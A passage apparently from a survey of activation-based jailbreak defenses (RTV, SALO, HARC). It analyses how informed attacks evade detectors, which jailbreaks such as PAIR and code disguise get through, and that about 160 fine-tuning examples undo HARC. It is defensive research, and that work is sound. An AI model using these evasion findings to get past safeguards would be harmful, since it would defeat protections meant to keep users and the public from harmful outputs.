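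Derya and Sunar attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. They argue that suppressing refusal pushes the layer-18 reading one way, while imitating a harmless prompt requires the opposite. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts either. In their plots, the earlier attack had moved the readings from the harmful side towards the harmless side, as an attacker trying to look harmless would want.

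The informed attacks don't show a conflict either. If looking harmless interfered with suppressing refusal, the model should have refused some of the prompts that evaded the detector. Of the 200 attempts, 11 evaded RTV, and the model complied with all 11. With so few cases the evidence is weak, but it fits the coupled failure at least as well as it fits a conflict.

A more plausible explanation is that the attacker has to bring many readings into the normal range at once and has limited control over the later layers. It would then be fairly easy to suppress refusal enough to get an answer, as the attacks did for about 95% of requests, but hard to do so without leaving an unusual pattern. The extra layers mattered less against the uninformed attack, since the five readings at layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of its prompts. Derya and Sunar didn't run the informed attack against a single-layer version,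 so it's unclear how much the other layers add against that attack.

RTV did much worse on some jailbreaks that need no knowledge of the defense. The comparison below covers nine standard jailbreak types, with 50 prompts each.

| Jailbreak | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (fluent rewordings by another model) | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| The other six types | 91–100% | 96–100% |

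JBShield had the advantage of 30 examples of each jailbreak type, whereas RTV uses none. Even so, RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts. The informed attack's 7% success rate is also not a worst case for the detector. Fluent prompts produce readings close to those of harmless ones, so there is little abnormality to find. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama 3 8B and chose the layers for that model. They also note that other researchers have fooled detectors that apply the same distance to raw activations.

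Reading activations at earlier tokens may help against some of these attacks. Hu and colleagues copied activations from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones, one position at a time, to find where they would cause a refusal. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in middle layers just after the word that made the request harmful, and weaker at the end of the prompt. Text an attacker appends can't change these earlier activations, but it can change those at the last five tokens, which RTV uses.

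SALO, the detector that Hu and colleagues built on this finding, learns from activations across a range of layers and tokens. It detected more than 85% of GCG prompts and more than 97% of AutoDAN prompts on several models, at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives on a deliberately tricky set of prompts. A jailbreak that rewords the request itself can still change the activations that SALO uses.

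### Training harm and refusal to rise together

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) changes the model instead of adding a program to it. Chua and colleagues designed it after finding that jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing either the harm signal or the refusal signal. They want "activation along either" to be enough to trigger a refusal.

HARC measures the harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at a template token after it:

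$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})$$

Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce a penalty. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. It is zero only when both signals reach 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is

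$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

which is zero only when neither signal is positive. A matching pair of penalties applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the harm signal can return once the model starts writing. Two more terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

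The penalties apply at two to four layers where the harm and refusal directions are most separate. Because training changes the model, the team remeasures the directions every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old. The two signals become coupled because both are trained to rise on the same prompts, though no term in the penalty directly requires one to follow the other.

The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers to four jailbreaks. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this an attack success rate, but a score of 0.09 doesn't mean that 9% of the attacks succeeded.

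| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | with HARC | Qwen2.5 7B | with HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception (fictional framing) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Disguise as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The average fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models, whereas CAST reduced it only to 0.355 and 0.589 in the same tests. General abilities stayed about the same, and refusals of safe but dangerous-sounding questions fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. HARC also lowered the average on two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, from 0.618 to 0.064 and from 0.523 to 0.148.

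Part of this improvement comes from ordinary refusal training. On three of the jailbreaks, training with only the last two terms lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling penalties lowered it further to 0.120. On Qwen, the same two steps lowered the score from 0.631 to 0.400 and then to 0.173. The coupling penalties therefore account for about 30% of the total drop on Llama and about half on Qwen.

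Disguising the request as code remained the most effective attack. These prompts raise neither signal in the original model, so training has almost nothing to strengthen.

### Either signal or both?

HARC aims for the opposite of JBShield's two-score rule. The linear model gives the change an attacker must make to avoid each rule. For example, an attacker might have to lower a harm reading by 3 to bring it below its threshold, or a refusal reading by 4 to bring it below its own.

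| Rule | Perpendicular directions | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both readings are high | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse if either reading is high | 5 | 4 |

If the defense triggers only when both signals are high, an attacker can evade it by lowering whichever is easier. Triggering on either signal forces the attacker to lower both, but it also causes more false alarms. HARC limits these by training both signals to stay low on harmless prompts.

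In the table, HARC's either-signal rule protects best when the two directions are separate, but HARC's training brings them together. Chua and colleagues found that after training, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions had risen sharply in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them. On Llama it peaked at layer 27, where the two directions had been nearly perpendicular before training. If one change to the input can therefore lower both signals, an attacker in the example needs a shift of 4 instead of 5.

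Higher readings could more than make up for this. If training doubled both margins, an attacker would need a change of size 8 to defeat one shared direction, well above the original 5. The cosine is also only a rough guide here, because the two directions belong to different tokens. Persona and rewording jailbreaks had each suppressed one signal on Llama before training but raised both afterward, so the defense did improve against those attacks. Coalson and Hong instead trained refusal to depend on several directions, and also cut attack success sharply. Neither result shows which approach better resists an attacker who targets the directions themselves.

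Chua and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts but can't see the model's weights or activations. They tested no attack designed around HARC, though they call such tests "necessary before strong claims about deployment". They also tried retraining the protected Llama model on harmful examples, as someone with access to its weights could. About 160 examples were enough to undo HARC, while undoing a training method that changes the model's activations more broadly took about 400.
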